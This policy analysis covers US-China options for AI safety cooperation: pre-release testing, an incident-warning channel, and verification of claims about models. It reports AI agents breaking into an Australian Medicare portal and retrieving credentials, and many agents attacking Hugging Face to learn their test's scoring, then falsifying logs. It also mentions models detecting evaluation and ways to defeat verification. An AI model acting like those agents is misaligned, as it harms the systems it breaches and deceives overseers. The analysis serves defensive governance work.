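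Governments could agree on a list of dangers that developers should test for before releasing a model. Cyberattacks and biological weapons are likely candidates, since American companies and the Shanghai AI Laboratory both treat them as serious. Washington could arrange more testing than its legal powers suggest. Anthropic has promised designated government partners early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and CAISI has had similar arrangements with OpenAI since 2024. For open-weight models, getting the results before release matters more than which tests are chosen, because a bad result can't stop a release that has already happened.

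Advance notice would give the other country time to warn its banks, hospitals and power companies. The idea is familiar, since the two defence ministries have had a voluntary arrangement since 2014 to tell each other about major military activities. Companies would worry that a rival might use the warning to bring forward its own launch or try to steal the model. The Trade Secrets Act also makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. Public notice avoids the legal problem. Anyone who read OpenAI's statement of 7 August had 27 days to prepare before Astra reached its first customers.

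Governments would find it much harder to agree on thresholds for withholding weights. American export rules exempt software that its makers have already distributed widely, and in May 2025 the Trump administration abandoned a Biden-era rule on exporting weights. Courts might also treat a ban on publishing weights as a restriction on free speech.

The companies' own thresholds are too vague for governments to adopt. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria that draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them. Companies have since revised some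 of these frameworks.

A better starting point might be a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its criteria are how far a jailbreak takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack still needs, and how easily others could discover the method. The first two would also suit open weights. Two governments could agree that a developer should withhold weights if the model would give a non-expert much more help with a biological weapon than any model already available for download.

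Such a threshold would restrict China more than the United States, because the leading American developers already keep their best models closed. Beijing would presumably want something in return. Chinese officials fear that American hacking tools will leave their telephone networks exposed, so Beijing might well ask for help defending them. Washington is unlikely to agree while it is tightening export controls.

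Under mutual restraint, neither country would release models above an agreed level, but each government could still let its companies build such models and its armed forces use them in secret. A limit on development would close that gap, but it would need far more intrusive checks and the participation of other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped development without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up within a couple of years. Both governments reject a slowdown, so mutual restraint is not a realistic subject for the first year of talks.

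### Whether the White House accord could support a promise abroad

On 29 September 2026, five days after Xi's visit to the White House, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out the four layers of control that each company should have:

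1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

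The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of the four layers obliges a company to delay a launch, keep weights private or tell a foreign government anything.

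Administration officials met company representatives on 3 December and set deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor, and announce a process for the controls that keep models out of systems they should not enter. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and they "will aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance.

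Governments have sometimes relied on voluntary steps. In the autumn of 1991, the American and Soviet presidents each announced cuts in short-range nuclear weapons without negotiating a treaty. But each president commanded the weapons he promised to withdraw, whereas Trump does not control Anthropic's models. A company could also leave the accord without breaking the law.

Competition weakens such promises further. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and that several measure risk relative to what their competitors have done. Under such a clause, an American company could justify releasing a dangerous model because a Chinese company had already released one, just when restraint would matter most. The pledges Chinese companies made in 2024 and 2025 have the same weakness, except that China's regulator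 can refuse a public launch.

The accord could still support modest promises. Washington could tell Beijing which companies had hired auditors by the deadline, what the auditors examine, and which minimum standards the companies had adopted. It could also promise to urge companies to test for particular dangers before launch, but not credibly promise that no American company would publish a certain kind of model.

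Congress could change that, and the accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Until then, California's SB 53 is the nearest thing to enforcement. A large developer that breaks its own published safety framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. If OpenAI wrote into its framework that it would never publish the weights of a model at the Critical level, California could take it to court for publishing them. The fine would be trivial for a company of that size, but the promise would have some legal backing, which the accord does not provide.

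## Warning the other side of an incident

Governments commit to less with an incident channel than with a promise about model releases, because nobody has to hold a model back. But each government has to find out quickly what its own companies' models have done, and then tell a rival about embarrassing incidents.

In his November speech, Bessent described the channel as a way for each country to promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report, citing the official text. That would cover an American company's agent straying into a Chinese network, but it does not obviously cover a government under attack asking the other whether it knows anything about the attack.

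### What a working channel needs

A warning starts with a company reporting an incident to its own government. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal requirement. California's reporting law covers only incidents that threaten life or serious injury, and New York's is not yet in force. Under both laws, companies report to the state government, and neither law provides a way to pass those reports to Beijing.

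China's written rules go further. Zhang and colleagues write that Chinese regulations already require companies to report incidents, and that guidelines from September 2025 sort AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guidelines apply to companies that offer generative AI services, so they may not cover an accident during a developer's internal testing, which is how the Australian and Hugging Face incidents began. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Rival governments would need that principle at least as much as companies do.

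The two governments then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan's focus on serious physical or economic harm implies a much higher threshold. According to Stanciuc, the American proposal of 20 September would cover incidents serious enough to count as national security events, which probably puts it between the two.

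Each side needs someone on duty who can read a technical warning and act on it. Triolo expects that dedicated technical staff could work within existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. In Washington, CAISI understands the models, but responding to cyber emergencies is CISA's job. In Beijing, the national computer emergency team, CNCERT, helped write the AI Safety Governance Framework and would be an obvious candidate.

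These officers need an agreed form so they don't spend the first hours of an emergency arguing about vocabulary. At a minimum, it should state the time, the systems affected, the developer of the model, whether the activity has stopped, how to block it, and how sure the sender is of each point.

A completed form would be sensitive for both sides because it would show the receiver what an unreleased model can do and give the sender's government details of a weakness in the receiver's network. Triolo thought the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that how long it lasted would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Each government could promise to use reports only for defence, but neither could easily check whether the other kept its promise.

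Melanie Sisson recommends that the message reach both leaders quickly if an incident affects nuclear command and control or similarly critical infrastructure. Officials well below the leaders should handle most incidents, because a president who hears about every stray AI agent will soon stop paying attention.

Washington and Beijing have published almost nothing about how they would warn each other of an incident. Their September texts do not define the term. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, who asked whether it covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and "who sits at each end". By early December, neither government had announced a responsible office, a message format, rules for protecting information or a rule for calling leaders. They may have settled some of these points in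 private.

### The Medicare breach in Australia

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal model, which lacked the usual public safeguards, to research medical spending. The model tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It opened both public and non-public files.

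Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages the government gave to parliament. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports the date OpenAI discovered the breach.

| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's discovery of it | 18 June to 11 August | 54 days |
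| From the discovery to OpenAI's email to Services Australia | 11 August to 10 September | 30 days |
| Until staff at Services Australia dealt with the email | 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours |
| Until Services Australia told the national cyber agency | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |
| Until the prime minister's office heard | 15 to 19 September | 4 days |

The top two rows add up to the 84 days that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, complained about. For 54 of those days nobody knew about the breach, so only closer monitoring by OpenAI or Services Australia could have produced a warning. OpenAI found the breach only when the attack on Hugging Face led it to look back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Services Australia had not noticed it, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted investigators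 to find out why.

The next 30 days are harder to excuse. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Sam Altman about a week before the government received formal notice. OpenAI sent that notice to a public mailbox for tips about security flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that staff checked this mailbox once a day and that it was prone to hoaxes. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour in its models. The framework puts cases that affect a third party on a "Slow Track" for security reasons, although it promises an initial notice as soon as possible.

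A five-day deadline running from discovery, like the European one for serious breaches, would have required notice by 16 August, 25 days earlier. The delay mattered because the agent had found a real flaw in the portal that somebody else could also have found. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said AI had cut the time between detecting a vulnerability and exploiting it from about two and a half years to about ten hours.

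A channel between Washington and Canberra would have made no difference to the first 54 days. It could have shortened the next 30 only if American law had also required OpenAI to tell Washington. It would have helped most in Australia, where the email sat in a public inbox for a day and a half. With a channel, a known American office could have messaged an officer on duty, and Australia's AI Safety Institute and its National Cyber Security Coordinator could have known within hours instead of nine days after the email.

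A channel alone might have saved about nine of the 93 days it took for word of the break-in to reach the prime minister's office. Adding a reporting duty might have raised that to almost 39. A channel could also add delay if a company had to wait for officials to approve a message, so companies have good reason to warn the victim directly as well.

OpenAI's email also mistakenly said the company had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. OpenAI apologised for its handling of the incident in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* quotes its new account, in which the model did retrieve credentials. An ally can accept such a correction, but a rival might well conclude that the first account was a lie. Warning early is still better than waiting for certainty.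 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). A message form with a space for what the sender does not yet know would make early warnings safer to send.

Australia has begun work on a domestic duty to report AI incidents, but the duty is less settled than headlines such as The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) suggest. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the government review's recommendation, which is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November, and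 Albanese said that national standards due by the end of the year would require proper notification. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* adds that the reporting deadline is still unclear and that companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties. Without such protection, a company that finds an old breach in its logs has a reason not to report it.

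### If Hugging Face had been Chinese

In the Hugging Face case, the victim knew about the break-in before the developer did. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. About 1,200 agents, including those that joined the attack, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. The attackers' main aim seems to have been to learn how their test's scoring software worked.

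Suppose the agents had done the same to a similar Chinese platform. Whether Washington had to report it would depend on the threshold.

| Threshold | Medicare portal | Chinese counterpart of Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| An agent gains unauthorised access (Triolo) | Met | Met |
| A national security event (American proposal) | Arguable: a government server, but no sensitive records | Probably met, given the number of agents and their falsified logs |
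| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | Not met | Probably not met |

A threshold based on harm would have missed both incidents. It is also hard to apply early, because a developer usually knows that its agent has broken into a system before anyone knows how much damage it did. Unauthorised access is the better trigger for messages between technical offices, while serious harm is a better trigger for involving ministers.

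Even with the lowest threshold, Washington could not have given a prompt warning, because it would have had nothing to report until 20 July. For a week after the attack, Chinese investigators would have seen traces of hundreds of coordinated intruders who had tried to cover their tracks. If they had traced any of this to American computers, they might reasonably have suspected an American intelligence agency. If Beijing had asked on 14 July whether any American company was running a large cyber exercise, OpenAI might have checked its logs several days sooner. Governments should therefore be able to use the channel to ask about incidents as well as to admit to them.

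### Accident or attack

The Straits Times cites an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who welcomed the idea of a hotline but found it unclear how either government would "assure the other a deliberate attack was not underway" if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. A government that had ordered a cyberattack could blame a company's runaway agent as soon as the victim noticed. Sisson sensibly distinguishes research accidents from deliberate attacks, but the two can leave the same traces on a server.

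How much a warning should reassure the receiver depends on how often an attacker would send one as a cover story:

odds of an accident after the warning = odds before it × (chance of a warning after an accident ÷ chance of a warning after an attack)

As an example with invented figures, suppose an official in Beijing thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. She expects Washington to send a warning saying there has been an accident after 80% of accidents, but after only 20% of attacks. If she receives a warning, she should then think an accident is four times as likely as an attack. If she instead expects Washington to send that warning just as often after an attack as after an accident, she learns nothing from it about which one happened.

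With the same figures, if the other side is silent, an attack is four times as likely as an accident. A channel that usually works therefore makes an accident look more like an attack if the developer hasn't discovered it yet, as in the week after the Hugging Face attack. The two governments could reduce this danger by agreeing on a holding message, in which one side says it has seen the reports and is checking with its companies.

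A warning is fairly good evidence of an accident if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything and explains exactly how the intruder got in, because a deliberate attacker would lose its access by sending it. But it isn't conclusive, since an attacker might give up one way in to protect another. The agents' own records would be weaker evidence because agents may falsify them, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. A developer might then pass on a false account in good faith.

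### How earlier channels performed

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between the American and Soviet leaders took hours to arrive. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, which began working at the end of August. It was a teleprinter link, not a telephone, and each side wrote in its own language.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow had its first serious use during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were heading towards the ship only to help it. This is the nearest precedent for an AI channel, which would have to give an innocent explanation for alarming activity before the other side reacts.

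In a September 1971 agreement, the US and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement also covered unidentified objects detected by missile-warning systems, so a government could report something it didn't understand. There is little public evidence of how well the agreement worked, since the worst case never happened. After an explosion on a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles near Bermuda in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev informed Ronald Reagan within about a day, even though Moscow saw no danger of a nuclear explosion.

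Moscow had been much slower to disclose the Chernobyl accident that spring. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government announced the accident only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention on early notification through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It requires a state to give immediate notice of an accident that may spread significant radiation to another country. It also specifies what the notice must contain and requires each party to name a contact point available around the clock. The AI channel lacks these three elements, among others.

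The convention's record is mixed, though states seem to use it reliably when an accident is too large to hide. Japan reported the Fukushima accident to the IAEA on the day it began in March 2011. But when monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium in the autumn of 2017, no government reported an accident. Scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals, and Russia denied being the source. The levels over most of Europe were too low to threaten health, so a government could also argue that it had no duty to report.

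A notice can also get lost after it arrives, as OpenAI's email did. Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket it launched in January 1995, but the notice never got to the Russian radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible American missile, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin.

The closest precedent between Washington and Beijing dates from September 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would use hacking to steal business secrets for commercial advantage. They also promised to respond to each other's requests about malicious cyber activity, and to set up a hotline for problems in handling those requests. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that Chinese intrusions had fallen sharply, but the fall had begun in 2014, so the agreement can't be the only cause. By late 2018, a senior NSA official was accusing China of breaking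 it. The ministerial meetings that went with the hotline lapsed after 2017, and there is no well-known case of the hotline settling a dispute.

On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, over the secure line that the two ministries had set up in 2008. The line was working, but Beijing declined the call and later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for one.

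### Whether anyone would answer

Critics of hotlines can fairly say that 2023 fits a pattern. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in the Biden White House, complained in 2021 that American calls on such lines rang for hours in an empty room. Beijing sometimes refuses to talk to show displeasure, and an AI incident serious enough to need a call would probably displease it.

Supporters reply that officials who deal with each other routinely are more likely to talk in a crisis. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) take this view in *Before the first AI crisis* and want Washington and Beijing to form the habit now. Their employer, the Institute for Security and Technology, is developing a crisis communications system, so it has some stake in the idea. The history of the Moscow line supports their view, since operators tested it every hour for decades and it was ready when Johnson needed it.

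Practice teaches officials how to use a channel, but it does not make their leaders willing to let them use it. The US and China had held regular naval talks for more than two decades when Beijing suspended them over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

That willingness seems to depend partly on what the caller is offering. In October 2020, a bad year for relations, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart because intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack. The Chinese general took the call, which offered reassurance that Beijing badly wanted. Austin's call in 2023 offered China little that it needed. A warning about a stray agent would tell the receiving country how to close a hole in its network, so its technicians would have a reason to read it even if its diplomats were refusing to talk.

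The warning should also be in writing. A written message to a technical office arrives whether or not a minister will answer the phone, and nobody has to be seen accepting it. The other state may still not believe it. In a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing would probably read an American message about a runaway AI agent in China's power grid and prepare for an attack anyway.

A channel has a good chance of working for ordinary accidents, which are far more common, if companies have to report them to their own governments first. A low threshold for warnings between the technical offices would give them real cases to practise on between crises. They could begin with an exercise based on the Medicare breach, since the Australian documents are public and neither Washington nor Beijing would have to reveal anything to take part.

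## Checking what the other side says

A country warned about a stray agent can look for it in its own network, but it usually has no similar way to check a claim that a model is safe. If an American official tells Beijing "we tested it and it is safe", Chinese officials have nothing of their own to compare that with. A government that had skipped the test would say the same thing, so the claim should not change anyone's mind.

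Writing from Tsinghua University, Dong (2026) describes the resulting deadlock in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. Beijing cannot separate American evaluations of closed American models from the interests of the companies that built them, and a Chinese pledge that no outsider can verify does little to reassure Washington. Dong thinks it is a mistake to rebuild trust before cooperating. Cold War governments agreed on seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections without trusting each other first, and Dong wants scientists from both countries to develop similar checks for AI.

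### What a check is worth

Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival has kept an agreement. It has a check that catches 80% of violations but wrongly flags 10% of compliant cases. In 100 such situations, the rival would have complied in 50 and cheated in 50. The check would pass 45 of the compliant cases and 10 of the violations, so about 82% of the passes would be honest:

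P(complied, given a pass) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

If the rival failed the check, the government's belief that it had complied should fall from 50% to about 11%.

The result depends heavily on a government's initial confidence in its rival. If that is only 20%, it should rise to just 53% after the rival passes the check. Passing a second check with the same error rates would raise the original 82% to about 95%, but only if the checks are independent. If the rival can beat both with the same trick, passing the second adds no further confidence.

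False alarms also add up, so a fully compliant country that goes through ten such checks has a 65% chance of failing at least one. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that inspectors can't tell from a technical mismatch alone whether the cause is cheating, a hardware fault or a mistake in the checking software. An agreement would soon collapse if governments treated every fault as a violation, but a cheater who can blame a malfunction has less to fear. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree in advance on stages of investigation that end in a finding of either error or malice.

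### The four parts of a claim about a test

Suppose Washington tells Beijing that a new American model has passed a test of whether it would help someone make biological weapons. Beijing would need to know that this test was run on that model, that it produced the reported result, and that the company then released the same model.

The developer can commit to a model without revealing it. It runs the file of weights through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters, and gives Beijing the string before testing begins. Changing a single parameter would produce a different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the weights. If a dispute arises, an examiner with access to the file can compute the string again and compare the two. A match shows only that the files are identical, so the developer could still submit a weak model and hide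 a stronger one. Cankaya's proposal would reduce this risk by requiring developers to commit to every version of a model saved during training, and to the software around it.

A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a chip that runs a program without letting the computer's owner see or alter it. To test a model this way, both governments would first approve the test program. The developer would then load its encrypted model, and the chip would use its built-in secret key to sign a statement of which program and model it had run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain that this could keep each side's sensitive data hidden from the other. Recent Nvidia chips already offer the feature. Oxford Martin AIGI, an AI governance group at Oxford University, considers it usable today for low-sensitivity computations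 on a limited scale, but thinks the most sensitive ones need serious investment in security.

Using chips for verification also requires trusting their supplier. Beijing would be relying on an American company's secret keys to confirm an American claim. It rebuked Nvidia in 2025 after US lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely, according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026). Scher and Thiergart also doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

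Inspectors could watch the test in person, but without special tools they would learn almost nothing about what a computer is computing. They are more useful for checking that nobody has swapped a machine or connected an extra cable.

The secured chip could sign the test score along with everything else. Alternatively, a third party that both governments accept could run the test and report the result, which would also deal with much of the distrust of hardware. But such a third party is hard to find. Singapore hosts meetings of Chinese and Western researchers, but in November 2026 it joined the United States and eight other countries in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman responded that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings, as VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports. Britain and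 Japan also signed the declaration, so Beijing might not regard any of these countries' institutes as neutral.

Washington would also have to know the result before it could vouch for it. Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company during training. Chinese regulators can inspect a provider's training data and algorithms, but current Chinese rules give no independent evaluator a continuing role during development, according to the analyst Poe Zhao, quoted in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

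Even a fully verified score can mislead if testers failed to bring out the model's full abilities or the model detected that it was being tested. Scher and Thiergart warn that, for this reason, many important properties may remain impossible to check even after engineers have solved the security problems.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, compute its hash and compare it with the hash recorded in the test. A compressed copy would have a different hash, so the developer would have to commit to a hash for each version it planned to publish. This check is easy and reliable, but it is only possible after publication.

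A closed service needs a more elaborate procedure, which Cankaya describes in roughly these steps:

1. Simple devices called network taps record the data going in and out of the developer's AI servers.
2. The other government receives only hashes of these records, and the developer keeps the records themselves.
3. The other government later picks some records at random. The developer has to bring the originals into an isolated set of computers, and cannot substitute different ones because the hashes would not match.
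4. Those computers run the declared model again on the same inputs, and each side's machines check the other's. If the declared model really produced the answers, the results should agree.

Random sampling reduces the number of answers that need checking. If 1% of a service's answers came from an undeclared model, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>). Cankaya reasons that cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty for being caught, exceeds the expected gain. Between superpowers, the penalty is the weak part of this deterrent. If the only penalty is the end of a dialogue that one side already considers unimportant, even a high chance of detection may not deter that side from cheating.

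### Six layers of verification

A rule about all large AI systems is harder to check than a claim about one test, because a government also has to show that it has no undeclared AI activity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into four questions. Were the declared models and outputs produced as claimed? Do the declared models have the required properties, such as a test score? Does the declared work account for all the activity in known data centres? Are there hidden data centres or large, scattered collections of chips?

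Their working paper sets out six largely independent ways to answer these questions. It draws on 18 expert interviews and had not been peer reviewed.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep protected traces of what they have run | Governments may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
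| Analog sensors | Meters estimate total computing from signs such as power use, and secured computers rerun samples of the declared work | Technical problems remain unsolved, and the checks need separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations through a confidential channel | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Interviewers look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
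| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and hacking | It is adversarial, and other countries cannot easily confirm the findings |

Baker and colleagues argue that a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance alone, and that several together would cover each other's gaps. Independent checks have the same benefit in the worked example. If a government finds a way to get a false reading from a power meter, its engineers could still report the violation.

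The three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but their effectiveness is the least certain. The three that rely on chips or devices will probably be possible to circumvent until researchers make substantial progress. An engineer who told a foreign government about a secret project could face prosecution for espionage in either country, so a whistleblower programme needs both governments' formal consent and strong protection against retaliation.

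Scher and Thiergart reach a similar conclusion about inspections, which they say could begin immediately. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. They think the vast majority of the other mechanisms they survey need years of research. One possible exception is a tamper-resistant unit with its own processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks its work. In November 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips.

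### Ways to cheat that remain open

Several forms of cheating would defeat the methods available now:

- Someone who extracted the secret key from a chip could make it report a false location.
- A developer could write code and data that look like permitted work when a checker reruns part of it.
- A government could split a forbidden training run between many sites, each too small to attract attention. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a site that might take part in such a run.
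- A country could simply keep some of its chips secret.

Hidden chips may be the hardest problem. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and asked which measures would fail first if dangerous models needed less and less computing power. They expect monitoring of declared sites and tracking of new chips to hold up fairly well. They don't expect the same of searches for hidden sites, because a small data centre looks like an ordinary building and there would be many more buildings to search.

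The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the data centres it has located house only about 15% of the total. It used public sources and looked for large sites, so intelligence agencies could presumably do better. Satellite images reliably show data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

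A site well below that size could still break a strict limit on training. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, so 1,000 of them running at 40% of that speed would reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the limit Scher and colleagues propose, in about 29 days. This is why their agreement would also monitor much smaller groups of chips.

Tracking chips from the factory is more promising than searching for buildings, because very few companies can make the chips. ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print the most advanced circuits, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all advanced processors, and three companies supply the specialised memory. But Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme would halt production at any plant that could not be monitored. Chinese factories would have to accept monitoring or stop making AI chips, and Beijing is unlikely to agree to either while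 Washington is restricting its access to foreign chips.

### Pilots in 2026

As of 2026, two companies are building small working systems. One of them, Lucid Computing, is fitting checks to two servers at a government-funded European research institute. Each server has eight H100 chips, and the checks are meant to verify where the chips are, what kind of work they do and which model they have loaded. The institute's security testers will try to defeat the system, and Lucid cannot review their plan in advance. The testers will publish the results whether or not the system holds up, according to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*.

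Lucid acknowledges that nobody has worked out how to scale the system from two servers to 100,000 chips, that it cannot reveal undeclared computers, and that it is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". The work is due to take 18 months, so a full result will probably come too late for the dialogue's first year.

The British engineering firm Amodo Design is testing network taps and repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*. A separate status review by the firm, which Lucid summarises, found good progress on the underlying algorithms but much less on turning them into a secure installation. Work to protect the computers that repeat the calculations and to ensure that taps are properly installed was behind schedule. Nobody had begun adversarial testing of the repeated computation.

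Both companies want governments to invest in this technology, so their statements about what doesn't work yet are more persuasive than their optimism. Neither describes a Chinese partner, which is a serious gap because Beijing would want its own engineers to attack any system before relying on it. The closest thing to joint work is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which Chinese and Western authors published five days after the Shenzhen summit. It examines how to turn broad goals into checkable claims, and concludes that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need further testing.

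### Which agreements need which checks

Few of the agreements that Washington and Beijing might reach in the near future depend on this technology.

| Agreement | What needs checking | Suitable checks | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging test methods | Whether a method works | Trying it on one's own models | Ready |
| Exchanging results for open-weight models | Whether the result is right | Downloading the model and repeating the test | Ready |
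| Advance notice of releases | Whether notices match launches | Public records, plus company records for restricted releases | Mostly ready |
| Releasing a model only after an agreed test | All four parts of the claim | Hashes, accepted testers, secured hardware and sampled reruns | Partly ready, with closed services the hardest |
| Human control of military decisions | What officers and software do inside secret systems | No accepted method | Not ready |
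| Limits on training | All large uses of AI chips, including hidden ones | Inspections, chip tracking and several of the six layers | Inspections could start, but most of the technology needs years |

Exchanging good practice needs almost no verification, because a government can try out a method before using it. If Beijing handed over a useless test, American testers would waste a few days. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests using the official dialogue to share limited information about emerging threats and the best ways to detect dangerous capabilities, and leaving less sensitive subjects to unofficial talks.

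Public launches provide most of the checking that advance notice needs. If a Chinese company launched a powerful model without the promised notice, the US government would find out that day. That would be too late for American banks and hospitals to prepare. But after a year, each government would know how reliable the other's notices were. Restricted releases are less visible. The governments could borrow the Financial Action Task Force's approach, in which countries adopt common standards against money laundering and review each other's compliance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) relays a suggestion that the same approach could help countries coordinate their oversight of computing without a formal treaty.

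The understanding on military AI that Bessent described is short but would be very hard to verify. An inspector can count missiles, but whether a weapon waits for an officer's approval may depend on a software setting, which a commander could change after the inspector left. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm independently. Methods for reading what happens inside an AI model don't yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

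### Whether checks would expose secrets

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspections were useful, but they also gave foreigners a chance to spy. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspecting. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* uses this episode to argue that AI agreements face the same conflict between checking compliance and protecting secrets.

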